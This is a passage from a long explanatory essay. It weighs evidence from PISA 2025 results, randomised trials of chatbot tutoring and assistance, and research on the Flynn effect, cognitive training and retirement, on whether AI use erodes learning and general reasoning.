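Pupils' performance fell most on questions about long texts. According to the OECD, "hasty reading", in which pupils read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. On a separate set of short, simple statements, the share of hasty readers rose from almost 7% to 11%.

Pupils might rush because they read less well or because they don't care about the test. PISA doesn't count towards anyone's grades, and in most countries pupils said they had put in less effort than in earlier rounds. If they had simply lost the stamina for a two-hour test, reading scores should have fallen most among those who took reading in the second hour. PISA randomly assigns which subject each pupil takes first, and the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* uses this to check. More often than not, the fall was larger among pupils who took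 reading first.

The OECD also looked for pupils who contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to every statement, such as agreeing both that they were lonely at school and that they made friends easily there. Slightly fewer did so in 2025 than in 2018, which suggests that pupils were still reading the questions. These checks give little support to Schleicher's general explanation that the drops in reading "primarily reflect a decline in focus and attention", though he may be right about long texts.

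### What pupils said about using AI

The OECD asked pupils how often they used chatbots for four purposes, on a scale from never to daily. Across OECD countries, 46% used them at least weekly "to help me learn", and 14% hardly ever used them for any of these purposes. The table shows how science scores, adjusted for pupils' socio-economic status, varied with use.

| Purpose | Science scores |
|---|---|
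| Drafting texts for assignments | Highest among pupils who never do this, lowest among daily users |
| Summarising a set text or researching a new topic | Highest among non-users; moderate users ahead of both rare and daily users |
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users level with non-users; occasional and daily users lower |

The largest reported gap is for drafting with AI. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gives adjusted average scores of 509 for pupils who never do it and 481 for those who do it daily. Across the three specific tasks, non-users scored around 20 points higher than users, about what a 15-year-old gains in a year of school. The gap varies widely by country, with pupils who drafted with AI at least weekly scoring 36 points lower in New Zealand but 24 points higher in Thailand.

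Family background can't explain the overall gap. Pupils who don't use AI tend to come from poorer homes, which usually means lower scores, so adjusting for background should make the gap wider. The OECD couldn't adjust for how well each pupil was doing before chatbots existed.

That omission is enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose chatbots have no effect on learning, and that half of pupils are strong, with an average score of 530, and half are weak, with an average of 450. If 20% of the strong pupils and 40% of the weak ones use a chatbot to write their essays, the users will average 477 and everyone else 496, a gap of 19 points.

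Pupils who rarely used chatbots to summarise texts scored lower than moderate users, which suggests that something like this is going on. If chatbots lowered scores by replacing practice, a pupil who used one this way once or twice a year should score almost the same as a pupil who never did, and better than one who did it every week. Two summaries a year can't have set anyone back by much, so rare users must differ from the others in some other way.

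Differences between pupils could also hide harm from AI. Daily users describe themselves as more curious than other pupils, and they might have scored even higher without it. The survey answers are also vague, since "to help me learn" could mean asking for an explanation or copying one out. The OECD says its data can't establish causes.

Frequent AI users whose lessons included checking the quality of AI-generated information scored slightly higher than non-users. This more hopeful finding has the same weakness, because advantaged pupils get more of those lessons. On average, the lessons had no association with scores once the OECD accounted for the background of pupils and their schools.

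The gap also seems too large to be the effect of AI. In most countries, at least half of pupils used chatbots to draft assignments once a month or more. If this had lowered each of their science scores by 20 points, the average would have dropped by about 10 points between 2022 and 2025. It dropped by 3, which could be due to chance. Something else could have raised science scores by the other 7 points, but reading and mathematics scores were falling in the same years.

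The evidence that best supports the AI explanation is that reading scores have recently fallen most among advantaged pupils, who use AI more. Between 2022 and 2025, their scores fell by 20 points, while those of disadvantaged pupils fell by only 4. The gap was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025, so all of the narrowing must have come after 2022. This would happen if chatbots were replacing work that advantaged pupils used to do, but also if the pandemic had hurt disadvantaged pupils more and they were partly recovering while everyone's reading got worse for other reasons.

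### Countries whose scores held up

Britain's reading and mathematics scores barely changed between 2022 and 2025, and its science score rose by 12 points. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) reports that reading declined significantly in Australia, Canada and Ireland over the same period. Teenagers in all four countries have much the same phones, apps and chatbots in the same language, so schools or families must account for some of the difference.

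Scores also held up where pupils use AI most. In ten countries and economies, more than 40% of pupils draft assignments with a chatbot at least once a week, and nine of these have comparable scores from 2022. Science scores rose by 12 to 26 points in six of the nine (Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Mongolia and the Philippines) and changed by no more than 2 points in the other three. Reading scores rose by at least 13 points in four of the nine. In Japan, where pupils use AI for schoolwork much less, science scores fell by 9 points and reading scores by 13.

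This doesn't show that chatbots raise scores. Several of the six started far below the OECD average and may have been catching up for unrelated reasons, such as better access to good schools. Countries with heavier AI use also tend to have lower science scores, but this is weak evidence that AI lowers scores, since many of them had low scores before chatbots existed. Still, any harm from heavy use wasn't enough to stop the six from improving.

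### Whether this is the Flynn effect in reverse

Three days after the results came out, the columnist Rich Lowry called them "the Flynn effect in reverse". He warned against relying too much on one test, but argued that such a widespread trend must have a widespread cause, and that new technology "fits the bill".

The two declines began with different generations. Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked with men born in 1975, while the OECD's reading average peaked in 2012, among pupils born around 1996. If both declines reflected the same loss of ability, they would probably have begun with people born at about the same time.

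PISA and IQ tests also cover different skills. The largest gains in the Flynn effect were on figure puzzles, which aren't part of PISA. A drop in reading scores is more like the drop in Norwegian vocabulary scores, which might come from less practice with words. Because PISA began in 2000, it can't show whether teenagers' school skills rose along with IQ scores before then.

Lowry's argument about technology does not easily explain the countries that did well. Reading fell significantly in 42 of the 74 places with comparable scores for 2022 and 2025, but phones and chatbots also reached the other 32. Lowry attributes England's relatively good results to its resistance to "faddish theories of instruction". If he is right, teaching can outweigh any effect technology has.

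He also quotes the OECD's statement that outcomes have stagnated or declined "in some cases for well over a decade", which puts the start of the trend long before chatbots. The line also appears in an essay by Schleicher, in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, which says "the data do not give us the answer" about the causes.

Lowry's worry about the future could prove right even if AI had nothing to do with the 2025 scores. He borrows an analogy from the education writer Daisy Christodoulou, who likens AI to cheap food. Once calories were plentiful, people had to exercise on purpose to stay fit, and once machines can think, schools may have to become "gymnasia for the mind".

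Germany offers the closest link between PISA and the IQ record. German PISA scores in both reading and mathematics have fallen by about 45 points a decade since 2015, equivalent to 6 to 7 IQ points a decade. On a figure-reasoning test that German pupils took alongside PISA, scores fell by about 5 IQ points a decade between 2012 and 2022. Pupils' reasoning may have weakened along with their schoolwork, or they may have tried less hard at both tests. If other countries added a short reasoning test to PISA, researchers could see whether reasoning and PISA scores usually fall together. If those countries also linked the results to pupils' scores from primary school, researchers could see whether the pupils who now rely on chatbots were already behind.

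## Experiments and surveys on AI assistance

Experiments can test whether chatbots make pupils worse at schoolwork, whereas PISA can't rule out that weaker pupils simply used them more. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI.

The final test has to take place without AI. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, describe the usual procedure: researchers give some participants AI while they learn or practise, then take it away and test everyone. Scores during practice measure aided performance, and scores on the final test measure unaided ability. Researchers often express the result in standard deviations:

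effect = (average unaided score after using AI − average unaided score without AI) / SD of scores.

An effect of 0.2 SD would put the average AI user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. On an IQ test, 0.2 SD is 3 points, but these trials mostly test one lesson or course, so their effects aren't changes in IQ.

### Trials in which AI users learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another had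 an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a guarded version with hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the guarded one raised them by 127%. Neither gain carried over to the exam, where pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had used no AI, and those who had used the guarded one scored about the same. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts these exam results to −0.19 SD for the ordinary chatbot and −0.01 SD for the guarded one.

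Most pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils today would copy fewer wrong answers, but they would also have less reason to check what they copy. The guarded chatbot withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, which the researchers had supplied, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers and how much from avoiding errors.

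AI assistance can also reduce how much adults learn when they pick up a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to use an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code). Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) that the 52 programmers, most of them junior, built two features and then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without one, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

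Because there were so few programmers, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. Programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the task, which is probably how they learned.

The headline loss in both trials is 17%, but the losses differ greatly in size. The Turkish pupils lost about 5 marks out of 100, which was 17% of a low average. The programmers lost 17 marks out of 100, about a quarter of what the others scored.

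AI may also make people give up sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI, but persisted less and did worse once they lost it. Less persistence could hurt people on any difficult task, so this result matters more for general thinking than a low score on one algebra topic. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence immediately after people lost the AI, when they may just have been annoyed at losing a useful tool.

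A chatbot can also teach people less than a search engine does. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had adults spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on the final test, especially on questions that required judgement, such as comparing two meal plans. ChatGPT tended to give people finished products, such as a meal plan, more than the principles behind them.

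In all these trials, AI users learned less than other people or did worse immediately afterwards. Neither is the same as losing an ability they already had.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan and colleagues studied 117 university students who wrote an essay and then revised it with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist tool, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT users improved their essays most, but they didn't learn significantly more about the topic or get better at applying it elsewhere. While revising, they also spent less effort on judging their work and thinking about what the task required. The researchers call this "metacognitive laziness" (metacognition is keeping track of one's own thinking). The trial did not find a loss of knowledge, although it is often cited as evidence of harm.

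A study of brain activity by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT received far more publicity. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Margondai and colleagues report that, after the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote accurately from the essay they had just written.

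Unsurprisingly, people's brains are less active when a chatbot does much of the writing. Someone using a calculator would probably also show less brain activity than someone doing long division, but that wouldn't mean they had forgotten how to divide.

Only the final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, could provide evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers reported that these people remained less engaged. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 of the 54 people took part in this session, and some of those were switching from no tool to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who had never used a tool had already done so in three sessions, so practice alone could have produced a difference.

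In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the original study's small sample, analysis of brain recordings, inconsistent reporting and limited transparency, and question whether other researchers could reproduce its analyses. The original study is reasonable evidence that people remember little of an essay they didn't really write, but very weak evidence that ChatGPT has any lasting effect on the brain.

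### Trials in which AI users learned more

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) built an AI tutor for a physics course at Harvard and tested it on 194 students. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the trial as a randomised crossover, in which each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, an advantage of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 SD. The classes used active learning, in which students work through problems together, so the tutor was compared with good teaching. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately after each one.

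The World Bank trial in Nigeria lasted longer. De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary pupils, some of whom attended after-school English sessions for six weeks, where they used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with guidance from teachers. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 SD in English and 0.21 SD on the school's ordinary end-of-term exam. The exam result is encouraging because the researchers didn't design that exam around their programme. However, the other pupils had no after-school sessions, so the gains include the effect of extra hours with a teacher.

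One of the strongest tutoring trials of 2026, in Sierra Leone, found a similar result that extra lessons can't explain. Google's LearnLM Team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to continue as usual or to use the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test taken without AI. Google makes Gemini, but the team registered its plan before the trial, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. About a fifth of the 1,763 enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis, which could distort the result if different kinds of pupils dropped out of the two groups.

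Contractor and Reyes's own trial is unusual because they retested students a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in some rooms could use ChatGPT. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher after a week. If AI had no effect, a gap at least as large as the later one would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

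Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, so cheating can't explain the smaller gain that remained after a week.

The table shows how much results vary, even between trials of similar tools. Contractor and Reyes describe all the trials except the programmers' one. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two versions of the AI help or for two tests.

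| Learners | AI help | Time with AI | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 839 Turkish school pupils | Ordinary chatbot; guarded chatbot | Four sessions | −0.19; −0.01 |
| 52 programmers | Coding assistant | One session | −0.74 |
| 572 students in Nottingham learning Esperanto | ChatGPT; ChatGPT with written advice | One session | +0.04; −0.12 |
| 275 programming students in Munich | ChatGPT; guarded tutor | 90 minutes | −0.01; −0.07 |
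| 334 economics students in Berlin | Tutor throughout; tutor after ten minutes | One session | +0.34; +0.13 |
| 211 American undergraduates | ChatGPT | 35 minutes | +0.28; +0.21 a week later |
| 759 Nigerian school pupils | Copilot with teachers | Six weeks | +0.24; +0.21 on school exam |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini in lessons | Eight weeks | +0.26 |

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials that compared students who had used AI with students who hadn't, testing both groups without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), which rules out the claim that AI always harms learning. But some of the largest gains come from small trials, such as 0.52 SD among 70 dental students and 0.67 SD among 187. If researchers are less likely to publish small trials that show no effect, the true average is lower.

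A Stanford review that Education Week described in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in schools could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect did not differ significantly between shorter and longer studies, or between versions of ChatGPT. If that is right, students won't automatically learn more from better models. But comparing shorter and longer studies can't show what years of use would do.

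### What separates helpful from harmful use

An ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores in Turkey and raised test scores at Middlebury, so the software alone doesn't determine the result. Most of the Turkish pupils asked for answers, while the Middlebury students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. The Middlebury students could also win prizes for correct test answers, and they had little reason to finish the essay early because everyone had to stay for most of the hour.

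Contractor and Reyes explain their result with a model in which students learn both by reading and by writing:

knowledge gained = a × effort spent reading + b × effort spent writing.

A chatbot that explains things raises a, because each minute of reading teaches more. If the chatbot writes the essay instead, students have much less reason to write. They also have less reason to read, because they can hand in a good essay without understanding the topic.

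Suppose a and b are both 1, and a student who puts 15 units of effort into reading and 15 into writing gains 30 units of knowledge. If a chatbot's explanations raise a to 1.5 and the student shifts to 18 units of reading and 12 of writing, the gain is 39. If the student also lets the chatbot write the essay, and puts in only 12 units of reading and no writing, the gain falls to 18. The same chatbot could therefore increase or reduce what the student learns, depending on whether the student still writes the essay.

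The Middlebury students' chat records fit this account. Students who used ChatGPT only to do the work handed in essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. Students who used it for explanations still scored 0.24 SD higher on the later test. However, only 9% of the AI users, about six people, just delegated the work, and students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those six may have cared less about the topic.

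The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial showed a similar split. Those who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged at least 65%, close to the programmers who had no AI. Each of these groups had only 12 people, and here too the better learners may have chosen the better way of working.

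Stronger evidence comes from trials that gave everyone the same AI and randomly varied how learners used it. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, and in four, learners did better on a later test when researchers steered them towards doing more of the work themselves. In Turkey, learners scored 0.18 SD higher when the AI tutor withheld answers and was supplied with correct solutions. Making secondary pupils take notes while using a chatbot to understand a text added 0.13 to 0.14 SD. A structured set of prompts for engineering students added 0.78 SD, but that trial had only 95 students.

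In the other two trials, steering didn't improve learning. The guarded tutor in Munich taught programming no better than ChatGPT did. In Nottingham, written advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't improve their exam scores. Good advice, or a tool that withholds answers, doesn't guarantee that people will put in the effort.

People seem to learn more from hints than from answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers, although more motivated people may have been more likely to ask for hints. People can also learn from complete explanations if they study them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which help that ChatGPT had written in advance produced a learning gain of 17%,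 compared with about 2% for no help.

Researchers know less about when to give this help. One theory, productive failure, holds that people learn more from an explanation if they have first struggled with the problem. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested this with 105 students on a reading comprehension task. A program decided when some students could use AI, while others had unlimited access or none. Students with timed access did better on the final test and judged their own performance more accurately than students with unlimited access.

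In the Berlin trial, by contrast, students who could use the tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained only 0.13 SD. Chance may account for part of the difference. A fixed wait may also work less well than letting students ask when they get stuck, because a student who doesn't understand the first page may learn little from reading further.

### Experienced workers

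The most direct evidence so far that people may lose a skill they already have comes from a study of doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose clinics had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This AI recognises images and isn't a chatbot, but relying on either might have a similar effect.

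The researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so something else could have changed between the two periods. Margondai and colleagues list the published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how likely they are to have adenomas. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

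The mix of patients would have to change a lot to explain the whole drop. If doctors found adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, for example, the share of older patients would have to fall from 67% to 37% to lower the overall rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A smaller change could explain part of the drop, and some loss of skill or attention could explain the rest. If doctors were simply less attentive when the AI was off, a few weeks without it might restore their performance, but the study didn't test this.

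Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which senior patent lawyers did better work without AI after having used an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to tell which parts of an AI draft were good and learn from them. This explanation would also fit the losses among mostly junior programmers, but two trials of such different work aren't enough to establish it.

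In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces and colleagues gave randomly selected adults an AI assistant to help with a workplace problem. They then took the assistant away and asked questions about the same problem, such as what had caused it. Contractor and Reyes report that less-educated adults kept part of the advantage AI had given them. This shows that these adults understood or remembered something about the problem, but not that they could solve a new one.

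### What people say about their own use

Surveys reach more kinds of users than experiments do, but they can't show that AI has eroded anyone's thinking. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link, which was strongest among younger people. This pattern could arise because AI use leads to offloading that weakens thinking, but it fits equally well if people who find critical thinking hard offload more of it and therefore use more AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the same people's thinking before and after they started using AI.

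Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But the survey measured how much thinking people said they did on a task, not how well they can think. Someone who trusts a chatbot to format a table has good reason not to think hard about the task. The finding is worrying mainly for tasks where people trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, because they may miss its mistakes.

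People are also bad at judging what AI does for them. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and users of the guarded one overestimated how well they had done. At Middlebury, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. If people can misjudge whether AI sped up their work, their impressions of how their thinking has changed over several years deserve little weight.

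### Longer records and missing tests of reasoning

Some researchers have used school records to follow students for longer than most trials do. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. They also did worse on entrance exams. Following the same students over time controls for fixed differences between them, but losing interest in school could lead a student both to start using AI and to get lower marks.

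Contractor and Reyes found that the exam losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. This pattern makes an effect of AI more believable and would fit with harm from lost practice. It may also explain why trials with a fixed study time can show better results than ordinary homework.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect on a commercial mathematics platform, using data from nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that a chatbot could easily solve with problems that it couldn't, because a general loss of interest in mathematics should affect both kinds. Students spent much less time on the problems that a chatbot could solve, and did worse on later supervised questions about what those problems taught. The researchers couldn't see who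 had used AI, so they inferred it from this pattern.

These records are the best evidence that ordinary AI use can reduce learning over months or years. But the records cover schoolwork, and most of the trials tested people on what they had just studied, usually within hours or days. None of the trials described here randomly gave some people AI and then tested general reasoning a year later, for example with unfamiliar figure puzzles. A trial like that would provide the evidence most needed to judge claims about AI and intelligence.

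Such a trial is also becoming harder to run, because it needs people who don't already use AI. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used it before Contractor and Reyes began their trial, so the trial compared students who could use AI for one more assignment with students who couldn't. If years of AI use had already weakened or strengthened the students' reasoning, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would not have shown it. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to start with children who had barely used chatbots and keep some of them from using chatbots for years, at home and at school.

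## From these findings to a prediction about whole populations

Short trials of AI are weak evidence for a forecast about a country's average IQ, so forecasters rely on the IQ record instead. They use it to make three arguments, each of which fails for a different reason. They project the recent fall in scores forward, treat AI as the next in a line of technologies, or point out that a population's average can change at all.

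### Where the three arguments break

Extending a trend works only while its causes persist, and nobody has firmly identified the causes of the fall. In Norway, average scores rose by about 2.2 points a decade up to the men born in 1975. Extending that trend to men born in 1989 would have predicted an average of 105.4, but the actual average was 99.4. Extending the later fall of 2.1 points a decade is no safer, since it would bring the average Norwegian IQ to zero in about 475 years.

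Even a forecaster who knew why scores fell would have to show that the cause was still lowering them. Suppose Norwegian boys lost vocabulary because cable television replaced reading. The loss should have levelled off once nearly every home had cable, and any later fall would need another explanation.

Earlier technologies had different effects, so comparing AI with them doesn't give a single answer. Broadcast television left American pupils' scores level or slightly higher, while cable lowered Norwegian boys' scores. Calculators did little harm to pupils who kept practising arithmetic. Justifying a prediction of loss based on Norwegian cable, or of little change based on American television, would require evidence about what AI replaces in people's lives.

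Oakley and colleagues call the rise and reversal of IQ scores "a natural experiment" in how people store and use knowledge. But a national trend has no comparison group, and over the same decades schools, families and television all changed and the test's vocabulary grew older.

The remaining argument, that the environment can change a whole population's average IQ, is sound. The twentieth-century gains of about 3 points a decade even give a rough sense of how large such a change could be, but none of this shows whether AI would raise or lower the average.

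### The arithmetic of a prediction

A forecast of AI's effect needs at least four numbers:

change in general reasoning = share of people exposed × effect on the practised skill × transfer × persistence.

The people exposed are those who use AI in the way that causes the effect, a smaller group than all account holders. The effect is how much they gain or lose, in standard deviations, on the skill that AI helps with or takes over. Transfer is the fraction of that effect that spreads to general reasoning, and persistence is the fraction that remains when they take the test. Multiplying the result by 15 converts it to IQ points.

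In a purely hypothetical case, half the population uses AI in a way that lowers each person's ability in some skill, such as algebra, by 0.3 SD. A tenth of the loss spreads to general reasoning, and none of it wears off. The population's average general reasoning score then falls by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.015 SD, or about 0.2 IQ points. If the whole loss spread, the average would fall by about 2.3 points. At the twentieth-century rate of 3 points a decade, the smaller loss would cancel about nine months of gains and the larger one seven and a half years.

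The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Share exposed | Effect on the skill (SD) | Transfer | Persistence | Change in average (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.3 | 10% | 100% | −0.2 |
| 50% | −0.3 | 100% | 100% | −2.3 |
| 50% | −0.3 | 100% | 25% | −0.6 |
| 90% | −0.3 | 10% | 100% | −0.4 |
| 50% | +0.26 | 10% | 100% | +0.2 |

The last row uses the gain from the Sierra Leone trial, and shows that the effect term alone determines whether the forecast is a rise or a fall. It is uncertain whether that term is positive or negative. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports another randomised experiment, in which access to an AI assistant did not significantly lower later unaided scores, perhaps because fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. The formula also needs the total effect after years of use, which no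 trial has measured, and it leaves out the kind of social feedback Dickens and Flynn described, which could make a lasting change larger.

Still, some of these numbers can change the estimate only so much. Going from half the population to all of it, for example, at most doubles it. Transfer could range from almost none to almost complete, so whether a loss of skill becomes a national decline in reasoning depends mostly on transfer.

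### Whether practice spreads

Psychologists have studied transfer mostly by trying to raise general ability through training. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, to a closely related task, from far transfer, to a loosely related one. If someone practises remembering the item two places back in a sequence and then gets better at remembering the item three places back, that is near transfer. A rise in their IQ score would be far transfer.

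One analysis pools 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The participants had trained their working memory, played video games, or learned music or chess, among other things. On average, they gained 0.12 SD on tasks unlike their training, equivalent to 1.8 IQ points. But many of the studies compared them with people who had done nothing. People who know they are in a training programme may try harder or expect to improve, so a fairer comparison group does some other engaging activity. When the analysis used only such groups and corrected for unpublished results, the gain was 0.00 SD. Gains on tasks similar to the training, known as near transfer, remained after the same checks.

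Many researchers in the field object to averaging such different programmes, since one might work while others fail. Gobet and Sala answer that the results varied no more between types of training than chance would produce. The evidence on chess is limited because only three samples had a proper comparison group.

Later work fits this pattern. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which also pools earlier meta-analyses, found a small improvement in working memory itself. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, older adults who did computerised brain training improved at the tasks they practised, but they did not improve more on other cognitive tests than people who had played ordinary phone games.

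If losses spread as little as these gains, the transfer term would be close to zero. But the training programmes consisted of only a few weeks of games, and years of mental work can have wider effects. A school year provides 900 hours of instruction (180 days at five hours a day), and the studies of schooling found that a year raises IQ by between 1 and 5 points.

It is less clear whether the schooling gains are general. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, the Scottish study described earlier, found that education acted on particular skills and not through the general factor. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains why that result might not rule out broader effects. One view is that a single underlying ability makes people good or bad at many tasks, while another, called mutualism, is that abilities correlate because they help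 one another to grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes the next science lesson easier to follow. If mutualism is right, education could act only on narrow abilities, but its effects could still spread from one ability to another, and so could the effects of losing practice.

### Whether disuse is as narrow as training

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, apply the training evidence to AI. They separate skills, which people learn by practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which people use in every task. In their view, handing the practice to AI will "almost certainly" make it harder for people to acquire a skill, and can make an existing skill decay. They expect basic abilities to decline less, because decades of attempts to raise them have achieved so little. When training does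 have an effect, they note, people mostly seem to use their existing mental resources more efficiently rather than gain new ones.

This three-page commentary has no new data, and the training studies alone can't support its whole argument about basic abilities, because an ability may be hard to raise above its ordinary level but easy to lower. Extra iodine does nothing for a child who already gets enough, but a shortage does lasting harm. Ordinary life may likewise give most people enough practice at thinking that more would add little, while much less would do harm. Cash and colleagues say only that basic abilities may be "more resilient", and they leave open what years of offloading would do.

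Retirement offers some evidence about adults who stop doing demanding work. Xue, Cadar and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of retirement on cognitive function*, followed 3,433 British civil servants for up to 14 years before and 14 years after they retired, testing them up to four times. Their recall of a 20-word list declined by 0.103 words a year before retirement and 0.143 words a year afterwards, or 38% faster. Over ten years the difference is about 0.4 words, or 0.17 SD.

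Abstract reasoning and verbal fluency declined no faster after retirement than before. For reasoning, the 95% interval makes it unlikely that retirement made these people lose more than about 0.2 extra IQ points over ten years. Civil servants presumably reason a good deal at work, so this is evidence that the effects of disuse can be limited to certain abilities.

But retirement differs from handing one's thinking to a machine. A retired official may still do crosswords, manage savings and argue about politics, and a chatbot could take over some of that too. People also choose when to retire, and those whose thinking is declining may retire early. Xue and colleagues got similar results after excluding people who had retired because of ill health or showed signs of depression, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

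Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) measured practice more directly in *Age and cognitive skills*. They used a German survey that tested 3,263 adults in literacy and numeracy and retested them three and a half years later. Among those in work, they compared people who often read and calculated, at work or at home, with people who seldom did. The skills of frequent users did not decline on average up to age 65, while those of infrequent users began to decline in the mid-thirties.

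The pattern fits "use it or lose it", although people may also avoid numbers because their numeracy is slipping. Reading practice may also help numeracy. Doing more reading was associated with better numeracy, even after the researchers allowed for calculation, whereas doing more calculation was not significantly associated with how literacy changed once they allowed for reading. Many numeracy questions include text, so reading practice may help people understand the question without improving their arithmetic. Either way, losing practice at reading could affect more than reading. The survey had no test of general reasoning, such as figure puzzles, so it can't show whether the effect extends that far.

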